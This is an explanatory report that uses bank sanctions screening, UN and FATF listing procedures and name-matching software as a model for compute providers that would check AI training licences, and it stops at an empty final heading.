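# Bank sanctions screening as a model for compute providers that check AI training licences

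## Why banks check sanctions lists and why compute providers might check licences

Economic sanctions are legal restrictions on dealings with a country, firm or person. Governments use them to put pressure on a foreign state, or to keep money and goods away from people such as terrorists and arms dealers. Some sanctions cut off nearly all trade with a country. Others name specific targets and depend heavily on banks. Banks must compare their customers and payments with official lists, a process called sanctions screening, and refuse business with anyone listed.

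Since 2023, AI policy researchers have proposed a similar role for compute providers, the firms that rent out or operate the data centres where developers train AI models. In the strictest version, a provider would refuse a very large training job unless the customer held an official licence for it.

### Sanctions and the banks that apply them

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs and enforces the country's sanctions. It publishes a list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list), which names people, companies, ships and other targets, along with aliases and details such as dates of birth. US persons may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any listed party's property that comes into their possession. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the country.

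Suppose a $50,000 payment to a listed arms dealer passes through a bank in New York. The bank must block the payment, which means putting the money into a separate account that earns interest, reporting this to OFAC, and holding the money until OFAC permits its release or lifts the sanction. The bank may not pass the money on or send it back. The dealer still owns the money but cannot use it.

Rejecting a transaction is milder than blocking it. A bank rejects a transaction when it is illegal but no blocked party has an interest in it, such as a payment between two unlisted companies for goods bound for a country under a US embargo. The bank returns the money to the sender, who has lost some time and perhaps a sale.

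The duty to freeze property applies to every US person, so a car dealer may not sell to a listed buyer and a bank may not lend to one. Banks do most of the work because they, unlike Treasury officials, see payments as they happen. They also hold the customer's file and can stop a payment before the money moves. A listed person can manage without a particular car dealer but can hardly run a business without a bank account. Supervising some thousands of banks also costs a government far less than watching everybody who makes a payment. The banks bear the cost of screening, and they take the job seriously partly because OFAC can penalise them even when they did not know whom they were dealing with.

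### Screening and money-laundering checks are different jobs

Banks use sanctions screening to check whether a party is forbidden, and anti-money-laundering monitoring to spot customer behaviour that looks criminal. Many banks run both from one department, and outsiders tend to treat them as one thing.

US banks must report any cash deposit above $10,000 to the government. If a shopkeeper who is on no sanctions list deposits $9,500 in cash every few days, screening finds no match. The pattern is still suspicious, because it looks as though someone is splitting a large sum to stay below the limit, which is known as structuring. The bank would report its suspicion to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, another Treasury bureau, without telling the shopkeeper, and it might well keep the account open. By contrast, if a listed official pays a dentist's bill, the bank must block the payment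 even though nothing about it is odd.

Screening customers against sanctions lists and spotting suspicious transactions both depend on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a bank to establish and verify who a customer is before serving them. KYC by itself forbids very little. It gives the bank a reliable name to screen and some idea of the customer's normal business, which the bank needs to recognise an unusual deposit.

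### Training runs, compute and the licence idea

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Using the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both need computing power, which the field calls "compute".

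A training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). US bills on advanced AI often use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A developer with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but running at 40 percent of that speed in practice, would need about 145 days to reach it.

In the proposals, a training licence is official permission to carry out a run above a set amount of compute, the licence threshold. The compute provider would check for it, and this check would resemble both of the bank's jobs. The provider has to know who the customer is and whether an official record shows a valid licence, which is similar to screening. Only training above the threshold needs a licence, so the provider also has to know how much compute the customer is using and whether the job is training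 at all, which is closer to monitoring. The SDN list is easier for banks to apply because its prohibition has no minimum size and covers payments as small as the dentist's bill.

### How the idea moved from banks to data centres

The comparison with banking became more common in 2023, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for techniques modelled on KYC to make AI developers more accountable. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) developed this idea into a scheme for the US government.

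Egan and Heim started from a gap in export controls. From October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities. A US rule of November 2026 now deals with remote access to chips. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on renting because they expected American providers to lose market share while China built up its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They preferred to rely on the control that renting gives providers. A provider can cut off rented chips at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has been sold abroad or control what its owner does with it. The provider also knows roughly how much computing each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into operations.

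They argued for watching compute in particular because AI capability has tended to grow with the amount of it, and because few developers can afford to build their own data centres. They noted that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. They proposed that the government set a threshold high enough to leave ordinary AI developers alone, and revise it as training methods became more efficient. Providers selling compute above that threshold would verify customers' identities, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched "high-risk" profiles drawn up by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the US would press other countries to adopt the same standards.

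All of this was called KYC, although it covers several different duties. One is to report customers who fit a risk profile, as banks do to combat money laundering. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to be able to make providers deny service to "entities of concern", and suggested export rules to keep above-threshold compute from firms on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. These measures are much more like sanctions screening. None of these duties amounts to licensing, because the provider still serves anyone the government has not singled out. However, Egan and Heim recognised that if later regulations applied to AI systems above a compute threshold, the provider would be a natural checkpoint.

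The following year, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) focused on the checkpoint in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They pointed out that governments already use private firms in this way. Airlines have to keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in certain cases. Some countries require telecoms companies to retain customer data, and financial institutions work under international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Based on these examples, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers.

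- **Securing.** The provider protects models and data in its buildings against theft and attack. Stolen weights would let a thief skip the training run, and with it any licence.
- **Record keeping.** The provider keeps high-level information on who used how much computing power, so that officials can see what is going on and investigators can trace an incident back to someone.
- **Verifying.** The provider checks who its customers are and, in broad terms, what they are doing, for instance whether a developer that passed a reporting threshold did in fact report.
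- **Enforcing.** The provider limits or refuses service to customers who break the rules. Among the examples are developers without a licence for their system, and models that are themselves unlicensed.

The licence check comes from the enforcer role, which Heim and colleagues propose most cautiously, saying that providers should be enforcers "in some cases". Their examples are refusals and shut-offs, which are closer to a bank rejecting a payment than to blocking it. A refused customer keeps the data, the code and the money, and can try another provider. Partly for this reason, they thought the scheme depended on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move their work to wherever the rules were weakest.

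Heim and colleagues argued that providers could probably use the billing records and basic hardware data they already collect to tell a large training run from other work and estimate its size. Providers could not tell what data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had carried out a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's own code and data. This suits a licence check rather well, because the authority that issues the licence, rather than the provider, would judge whether a model is safe. Customers might still disguise their workloads, which Heim and colleagues listed among the unsolved problems.

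A more awkward difference from banking is who the customers are. A bank mostly screens outsiders. Heim and colleagues observed that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or at firms in close partnership with them. The company that checks the licence may therefore be the one that needs it, or a major investor in that company. They wanted in-house computing to count like any other, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. That would settle the legal definition, but a company would still be checking itself, which weakens the comparison with a bank and its customer.

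Heim and colleagues used President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as their case study because it had begun to give providers the role of keeping records on foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, no country or international body appears to license training runs. The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, but they do not need permission to train it. In the United States, the Trump administration in practice wants to approve advanced models after training but before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

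A Senate bill in the previous US Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and had a section on frontier models, certain chips and "infrastructure-as-a-service", the industry's term for computing power that providers rent out.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead regulate AI developers without requiring a licence for training runs. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out tiers of duties that increase with the developer's size. Every developer of a covered model would have to publish a report on it at release and notify the government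 of serious safety incidents. Large developers would also need a published plan for managing catastrophic risks and a yearly independent audit. The very largest would have to hire a government-licensed outside body to assess their safety work continuously.

The closest thing to a training licence in the July text is a filing requirement. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has paid a fee and has a current disclosure statement on file, naming the company, its main owners and its contacts. The official in charge publishes a list of those who have filed, but does not approve anything. A compute provider could check that list quickly, but the bill does not require it to. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and had more than $50 million in revenue over the same period. The penalty for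 not filing is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company that spends that much. Because of the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with no product yet could train above the threshold without filing.

The emergency powers have more force. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. The order would bind the developer and anyone who has "actual notice" of it and acts in concert with the developer. A compute provider that received the order and kept the chips running would plausibly face penalties of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. This only partly resembles sanctions screening, because banks have to look for names on OFAC's list, whereas a provider would have to act only once it actually knew of the order.

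Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. They consider it the least prescriptive of three serious proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, which is a licence for the product. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to limits "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious such input, so the Center could perhaps cap the size of a training run without licensing it.

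## How a UN Security Council listing reaches a private bank

American law makes OFAC's list binding on anyone in American jurisdiction. Many other names that banks screen for come from the United Nations Security Council, which has no authority over any bank. The Council can order governments to freeze a person's money, and the UN Charter commits them to comply. Each government then needs its own law to bind its banks. An international AI body that kept a register of training licences would have the same difficulty, because its members would be governments and most of the chips are privately owned.

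### From a proposal to the Consolidated List

The Council created a sanctions regime against the Taliban with resolution 1267 in October 1999. That regime now covers al-Qaida and ISIL, also known as Islamic State. In October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council adopted resolution 1718, which imposes sanctions on people and firms that support the country's weapons programmes. Each regime has its own committee of all fifteen Council members, which runs the regime and keeps its list of names.

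The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set out how a government proposes a name for sanctions under resolution 1267. If a government believes that a money trader moves funds for ISIL, it should first ask the trader's home country for information. It then fills in a standard form with details such as the trader's aliases, date of birth and passport numbers, and attaches a statement of the case. It has to show that the trader is "associated with" ISIL or al-Qaida, but it does not need a criminal charge or conviction, because the sanctions are meant to be preventive.

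The committee's chair circulates the proposal, and if no member objects within ten working days, the trader is added to the list. An objection stops the listing unless a member takes the matter to the full Council. A member that wants more time can place a hold, normally for up to six months, which can be extended by three. The listing goes through when the hold expires unless a member has objected. A government can therefore delay a listing for a while without declaring its opposition, but to block it, the government must eventually tell the other members that it objects.

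The UN Secretariat updates the list the same day if it can, and otherwise by the end of the next working day. It also updates the Consolidated List, which combines the names from all UN regimes, and sends every member state a diplomatic note.

National supervisors, the agencies that oversee banks and other financial firms, pass the news on, sometimes in very plain notices. The BVI Financial Services Commission told firms in the British Virgin Islands that the list had changed on 3 December and linked to the UN's press releases (*Changes to the 1267 Sanctions List*, 2024). The Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022) did much the same when the committee removed two entries. The bank then loads the change into its screening software. If the trader has an account, the bank freezes it and reports to the authorities.

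Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted in September 2001, also obliges every state to freeze terrorists' assets, but it leaves each state to decide who the terrorists are. One state can ask another to freeze somebody's money, and the second state judges the evidence for itself. The resulting lists vary. The US lists the whole of Hezbollah, for instance, whereas the EU chose in 2013 to list only its military wing.

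### Three ways to give a listing legal force

Britain has the quickest method. Under regulations the government drew up in 2019 for its departure from the EU, anyone the UN committee lists is subject to an asset freeze in Britain without a minister having to decide. Officials still need to update the list that British banks use, which usually takes a day or so.

The EU has to implement a UN listing itself. For the al-Qaida and ISIL list, the European Commission amends an annex to an EU regulation, and the change applies directly in all 27 member states once the Commission publishes it. This usually takes days. Until then, a European bank could lawfully pay out the trader's money, so some member states impose a temporary national freeze.

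In the United States a UN listing has no direct effect on banks. OFAC adds the name to the SDN list under an executive order, using its own file of evidence. Often there is no delay, because the US proposed the name and had already listed it at home. If another country proposed it, OFAC may need time to build a case, and the law sets no deadline.

A government that copies UN listings automatically is fast but gives up the chance to check the evidence, which the American method keeps.

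### The pressure to act "without delay"

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its standards reach 205 countries and territories through nine regional sister bodies, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*. Recommendation 6 covers UN sanctions on terrorists, including the national listings under resolution 1373. Recommendation 7 covers UN sanctions on weapons proliferation, such as those on North Korea. Under both, countries should freeze assets "without delay", because a customer who hears about the listing first can empty an account in minutes. For a UN listing, FATF defines "without delay" as ideally within hours.

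FATF cannot fine anyone and relies on peer review, in which experts from other countries assess whether a country has the right laws and, separately, whether those laws work in practice. FATF (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws across its 40 recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Its effectiveness ratings for 120 countries were much worse, as the table shows.

| Share rated highly or substantially effective, 2022 | FATF's own members | Members of regional bodies only |
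|---|---|---|
| Keeping terrorists from raising and moving money | 32% | 9% |
| Applying UN sanctions on weapons proliferation | 48% | 18% |

The terrorism rating covers both how well a country freezes assets and how well it protects charities from abuse. A more direct measure is that only 34 percent of a sample of 59 countries gave legal force to UN proliferation listings without delay.

FATF (2025) reported that 16 percent of assessed countries apply proliferation sanctions effectively. This is lower than both 2022 figures, which suggests that countries assessed since then did worse than those assessed earlier.

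Countries with serious weaknesses can be placed on what outsiders call the grey list. A listed country has promised to fix particular problems by agreed dates and is monitored more closely until it does (FATF, 2026). FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June. One was the British Virgin Islands, so prompt notices from the supervisor are evidently not enough to keep a place off the list. In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's Reuters report, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

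FATF's grey list has an effect because banks use it. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network tells American banks to take FATF's view of a country into account in their risk policies. A foreign bank may then ask customers from a grey-listed country more questions, or drop them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. A loss of that size gives a finance minister good reason to get the missing laws passed.

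Iran, North Korea and Burma are on a stricter list, and FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against the first two. Large powers seem harder to list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on either list.

### Getting off the list

In its first years, the 1267 regime gave listed people no independent review. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was listed in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets without disclosing the evidence. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled that freeze. It held that EU law must respect basic rights, including the rights to a defence and to judicial review, even when it carries out a Security Council decision. The court did not rule on the UN listing itself. The EU renewed the freeze with a short summary of reasons, but lost again in court, with the final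 ruling in 2013.

The judgment meant that European governments could breach their duty to the UN by obeying their own court. The UN General Assembly had already called in 2005 for "fair and clear procedures" for listing and delisting (Fourth Freedom Forum, *Human rights and Targeted Sanctions*, 2020). In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to leave the 1267 list. Kadi applied and was removed from the list in October 2012.

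The voting rule gives the Ombudsperson's view unusual weight. One committee member's objection is enough to keep a new name off the list, but not to stop a removal that the Ombudsperson recommends. When the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off 60 days after the chair circulates the request, unless all fifteen members object in writing or one of them refers the case to the full Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

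People on the North Korea list and other UN lists apply through an office called the Focal Point, rather than through an Ombudsperson. The UN Security Council (2024) adopted a new procedure for this office.

### When the powers disagree

The process depends on the Council's permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) all agreeing, or at least not objecting. On North Korea, that agreement has largely gone. In January 2022, China and Russia held up five names that the US had proposed for the 1718 list.

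From 2009, a UN Panel of Experts investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions. Its public reports named ships, front companies and middlemen, many of them not on any sanctions list, and banks used the reports to detect North Korean business they would otherwise have missed. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the Panel's mandate, and the Panel closed at the end of April. China had abstained, and the other thirteen Security Council members had voted in favour. The sanctions themselves stayed in force. Eleven countries, including the US, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate. Evasion has not slowed since the Panel closed. FATF counts the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025 among North Korea's sources of revenue.

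The dispute over Iran is more basic, because the powers disagree about whether the sanctions exist. Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, with an unusual safeguard called snapback. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so no single country could stop the sanctions from returning.

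Britain, France and Germany made the complaint against Iran on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed in September with only four votes in favour, and the three governments and the US regard the old sanctions as back in force since the end of that month. The EU and Britain restored their own measures within days. Russia and China maintain that the complaint was invalid and that the sanctions have not returned. The snapback clause got round the veto but provided no way to make Russia and China comply. A bank in Frankfurt must now freeze assets that a bank in Moscow may handle freely under the Russian government's reading.

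Adding new listings would be difficult even if everyone accepted the return of the old ones. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737*, written for the original Iran sanctions, required consensus, so Russia or China could block any new name.

FATF has stayed more united. It also works by consensus and includes China, but in October 2026 it was still calling for countermeasures against Iran. Its complaint is about Iran's financial laws, which its members may find easier to agree on than a nuclear programme.

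### The same chain for training licences

In an equivalent system for AI, an international body would keep a register of licensed training runs, national regulators would oversee the compute providers in their territory, and a provider would check the register before starting a very large job.

| Bank sanctions | Training licences | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Council resolution | Treaty among states that host large data centres | Only for states that join |
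| Sanctions committee | International body or national regulators that grant licences | Needs different voting rules |
| UN Consolidated List | Licence register | Yes |
| National law | Law obliging providers to follow the register | Yes, ideally with automatic effect as in Britain |
| Supervisor and bank | AI regulator and compute provider | Yes, with far fewer firms to supervise |
| Ombudsperson and courts | Independent review of refusals and withdrawals | Yes, though some evidence would be secret |
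| FATF reviews and grey list | Peer inspections backed by control of chip supply | Partly |

The Security Council can bind every UN member with nine votes and no veto, whereas a new AI body would have to persuade each state to sign. It would need nearly all of the few countries with data centres large enough for a frontier training run, but not all 205 members of FATF's network. Heim and colleagues expected other governments to worry about privacy and American oversight of data centres on their soil. Those governments might accept an international register more easily than one kept in Washington.

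The committee's voting rules would cause trouble if the new body copied them. When a sanctions committee is deadlocked, the proposed target can keep doing business. If a licence needed every member's consent, a deadlock would stop the training run, and any government could hold back its rivals' developers by objecting. It would probably be better if national regulators granted licences under common criteria and the body recorded them. That is closer to resolution 1373 and has the same weakness, since a lenient regulator could license runs that others would refuse. As a compromise based on the Ombudsperson's rule, independent experts could review a disputed licence, and their recommendation would stand unless all the members, or a large majority, rejected it.

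Speed would matter less for compute providers than it does for banks. A two-day delay can ruin an asset freeze, but it is little more than 1 percent of a 145-day training run. If a new licence reaches the register late, the developer loses some time and nobody is in danger. But withdrawing a licence during a run is urgent, and the British approach is attractive for that case. National law would define a valid licence as one that the register currently shows.

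If an EU law made a provider cut off a developer because of an entry in an international register, the Kadi judgment would probably allow the developer to ask the EU's courts to review that law, and the developer would expect to be told the reasons for the entry. Some of those reasons might come from secret tests of dangerous abilities, much as the evidence against Kadi came partly from intelligence. The body that keeps the register would need a way to show such material to a judge or an independent reviewer from the start.

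FATF's role is the hardest to fill. Peer inspectors could visit data centres and, because there are so few large providers, test every one, for example by trying to order an unlicensed training run. They would have to visit more often than FATF does, because its current round of reviews takes about six years and AI changes much faster than that. They should also test from the start whether the rules work, since many countries have passed the laws FATF calls for without making them effective. Compute providers might learn faster than most newcomers. In FATF's 59-country sample, banks in more than two-thirds of countries understood their duties on proliferation at least moderately well, while estate agents, lawyers and similar businesses mostly did not. Large cloud companies resemble the banks in that they already have legal departments that deal with export controls.

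A bad report also has to lead to a penalty for the country. Grey-listing hurts because thousands of foreign banks react to it. Data centres do not depend on one another as banks do, but they do need advanced chips, which come from a handful of companies. Egan and Heim mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the US should allow sales of the most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards. Members of an AI body could similarly restrict sales to countries whose providers ignore the register. This would be a stronger penalty than the grey list, but the decision would lie mainly with the US and a few allies, so other countries might see it as American policy rather than the judgment of their peers. It would also have less effect on China, which is developing its own chips.

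The participation of China and the United States matters most, and both are used to having a veto. If they disagreed about a licence, each country's providers would follow their own government, as banks do with sanctions on Iran. The treaty could at least give the inspectors a permanent mandate that members could end only by agreement, so that no single country could shut them down by blocking a renewal, as Russia did to the UN's North Korea panel in 2024.

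## How screening software matches names and payments

Once a name is on a sanctions list, a bank has to find out whether the listed person has an account and whether any payment involves them. A large bank has millions of customers, so software makes the first comparison and staff look only at the cases it flags. *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines screening as the comparison of one string of text with another. Many of the difficulties in screening come from names that people write in several ways.

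### Preparing the lists

A bank first chooses which lists to load. An American bank needs the SDN list. An international bank usually adds the UN, EU and British lists, and perhaps a private list of names that worry its own investigators. Many banks buy the lists from a vendor, which puts them into one format, removes duplicates and adds foreign spellings. But the vendor's update may arrive later than the government's.

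Old entries can be hard to use because they lack details such as a date of birth. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 people and entities from the SDN list, including dead people, defunct companies and some targets from more than 20 years ago. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, OFAC also added identifying details to 22 entries and cleared up 18 sets of duplicates.

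Some aliases are too vague to search for. OFAC's *Weak Aliases* gives "Ahmed the Tall" as an example. OFAC does not expect banks to search for such nicknames, but an analyst can use one to confirm a match that the software found another way.

The software then cleans the data on both sides. It converts names to lower case, strips accents and punctuation, and treats "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word. If it skips one of these steps, it can fail to match two versions of the same name.

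### Screening customers and payments

A bank should screen a customer before opening an account, and again whenever the list or the customer's details change. Many banks rescreen all customers daily, and EU law relies on daily customer checks for instant payments in euros. For a company, the bank also screens the owners it has identified. The Wolfsberg Group also includes employees, suppliers and the landlords of the bank's offices among those to be screened.

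Payments need their own check because the other party is often another bank's customer. Suppose a company in Ohio pays a machine-parts supplier in Dubai. The software checks the names of the sender, the recipient and the banks along the route against the sanctions lists, and the addresses against a list of embargoed places. It also searches the free-text line, where the sender may have typed the name of a ship or port. It doesn't check the amount, date or reference number, because sanctions lists contain nothing to compare them with.

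The bank has to finish this check before it commits to moving the money. Banks commonly screen cross-border payments in real time, but may skip this for domestic payments if the other bank has already screened its own customers under the same laws. Trade finance takes longer to screen because staff may have to scan or type in paper documents that name the ship, the insurer and the ports.

### Scoring a name

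Fuzzy matching gives each pair of names a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100, and raises an alert when the score reaches a chosen cut-off. For example, OFAC added Saeed Ghasempour to the SDN list in *Counter Terrorism and Iran-related Designations; Counter Narcotics Designations Removals* (2026), with the alternative spelling Sa'id Ghasempur. A customer's passport might spell the surname Qasempour, which is another way to write the same Persian name in Latin letters.

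The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Turning Ghasempour into Qasempour takes two, because the G becomes a Q and the H disappears. Dividing by the length of the longer string converts the distance, d, into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer string) = 1 − 2/10 = 0.80, or 80 percent

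Jaro-Winkler similarity starts from the number of matching characters. Two characters match if they are the same and their positions are close enough. The maximum gap is half the length of the longer string, rounded down, minus one, which gives four places here. The Jaro score is:

J = ⅓ × (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m)

The lengths of the two strings are a and b, m is the number of matching characters, and t is half the number of matching characters that appear in a different order. Ghasempour has ten letters and Qasempour nine. Eight letters match and they are in the same order, so t is zero:

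J = ⅓ × (8/10 + 8/9 + 8/8) = 0.896

The Winkler adjustment rewards names that begin alike:

JW = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

Here p is the number of letters the two names have in common at the start, up to four. Ghasempour and Qasempour differ at the first letter, so p is zero and the score stays at 89.6 percent. The table gives scores for other surnames.

| Customer's surname | Same name as Ghasempour? | Edit similarity | Jaro-Winkler |
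|---|---|---|---|
| Ghasempur | Yes, and on the list as an alias | 90% | 98.0% |
| Qasempour | Yes, in another spelling | 80% | 89.6% |
| Hashempour | No | 80% | 93.3% |
| Ghasemi | No | 60% | 89.1% |

Qasempour is another spelling of Ghasempour, while Hashempour is a different surname. When each is compared with Ghasempour, they score the same on edit similarity, but Hashempour scores higher on Jaro-Winkler. A bank that screened for Ghasempour using Jaro-Winkler with a cut-off of 90 would investigate Mr Hashempour and miss Mr Qasempour. Lowering the cut-off to 89 would catch Qasempour but also flag everyone called Ghasemi, a common name in Iran.

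Comparing how names sound can help, but not much with the spellings Ghasempour and Qasempour. As of 2020, OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* combined Jaro-Winkler with Soundex, an old method that keeps a name's first letter and turns the following consonants into digits. Soundex codes them as G251 and Q251, which still differ in the first letter. A better system would store more spellings of the name or compare it in the original script.

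### Choosing the cut-off

OFAC does not recommend a cut-off score for name matches and leaves the choice to each user. Thomson Reuters, which sells screening software, reports in *DPS Search Engine* that most of its customers choose 80 percent. That figure means little outside a given product, because another product's formula can give the same pair of names a very different score.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested how many listed people a cut-off of 85 would catch. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 fictitious customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the British and EU lists, with their names written as they might appear in a bank's records. The test compared fuzzy matching that ignores word order with the same matching plus an AI model that turns names into numerical codes and can compare names written in different alphabets.

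| How the listed person's name appeared | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with the AI model added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name, known alias or changed word order | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a name in Cyrillic script | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

The weakest result came from ordinary spelling conventions, such as writing Abd al-Rahman as Abdurrahman. The software can miss such a name even when nobody is hiding anything, and if it raises no alert, no analyst reviews the customer.

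Adding the AI model found 22 more listed people but raised 1,560 more alerts, or about 70 for each additional person found. The exact ratio depends on the test, since Huyut deliberately included many innocent people with names similar to those on the list. But whenever banks loosen a filter, they face the same trade-off between finding more listed people and having more alerts to review.

### From an alert to a decision

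An alert starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a match. In guidance updated in September 2026, OFAC advises firms to check first which list the alert refers to, because many screening products also search lists that OFAC does not run, such as the FBI's Most Wanted. The analyst then compares the full list entry with everything the bank knows about the customer or payment, including dates of birth, passport numbers and addresses. If that is not enough to tell whether the match is real, the bank can ask for more, such as a birth certificate or a company's registration papers.

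If only the surname matches and the date of birth is different, the bank can release the payment. If several details match and nothing rules the match out, the bank checks whether an exemption or a permit from OFAC allows the payment. Otherwise it blocks or rejects the payment, reports this to OFAC within 10 business days, and keeps records of how it decided.

OFAC used to tell firms to call its hotline if they found several similarities to a sanctions-list entry. It now declines to confirm matches, so the bank must decide for itself and is responsible if it is wrong. Wrongly blocked money can also be hard to release. When OFAC (2024) revised its reporting rules, one commenter questioned whether it had the authority to make banks ask permission before releasing money blocked on a false match.

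Language models could take over some of this work. Allen and Hatfield of the US Federal Reserve tested them on 2,756 pairs of company names and street addresses in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025). The larger models cut false alarms by 92 percent and raised detection by 11 percent compared with the best fuzzy method. Most of the gain came from distinguishing different companies with similar names from different spellings of the same company's name. The fuzzy methods gave these two kinds of pairs almost the same average scores. The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower, which matters for payments, so Allen and Hatfield suggested using exact and fuzzy matching for the clear cases and sending only the doubtful ones to a language model.

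Huyut tested three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, in the role of a first-line analyst and compared them with a simple rule that dismissed an alert only if the dates of birth clearly conflicted. The rule passed 24.4 innocent people per 1,000 customers to a second investigator, while the models passed on between 0.6 and 16.9. However, the models also dismissed 1.6 to 2.2 percent of the listed people who had triggered an alert, and the rule dismissed none of them. In the planned analysis, the models had appeared about as safe as the rule, but that result reversed when Huyut excluded 21 test customers found to have faulty dates of birth. Huyut concludes that a bank should use such models only after a fixed date check, and should send every doubtful name to a person.

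### Why most alerts are false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts when true matches are rare. Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 10 involve a listed party. If its software detects 99 percent of true matches and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of all other payments, it will produce about 5,000 false alerts and about 10 true ones.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
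- Share of alerts that are true: 9.9 / 5,010 ≈ 0.2 percent

Only about one alert in 500 is real. At five minutes each, the bank would need more than 400 hours of staff time to find ten payments. Perfect detection would hardly change this, because it would add only a tenth of a true alert on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent would help far more, leaving about 500 false alerts and making one alert in 50 real. An analyst who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts in a row may dismiss a true one out of habit, so the false alarms probably reduce detection too.

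Published estimates usually put the share of false alerts at more than 90 percent. The calculation's 99.8 percent is consistent with that, but the range is wide. If 90 percent were false, one alert in ten would be real instead of one in 500, and the analyst's job would be very different.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent may also be too low. Starling Bank, a mainly app-based British bank, had to rescreen almost 4 million past payments. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports that this produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. Rescreening 3.5 million customers produced about 48,000 alerts, or 1.4 percent. Starling was searching for breaches it had missed and may have used a wide filter, so these rates could be higher than in daily use. The FCA did not publish how many of the alerts were real, only that the payments review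 found "a number of potential financial sanctions breaches".

Banks keep "good guys" lists of customers they have already cleared, to avoid reviewing the same harmless match every day. But if the government adds a name to the sanctions list or changes an entry, an old clearance may no longer be valid, and the bank has to reopen the case.

### How Starling and Apple missed listed names

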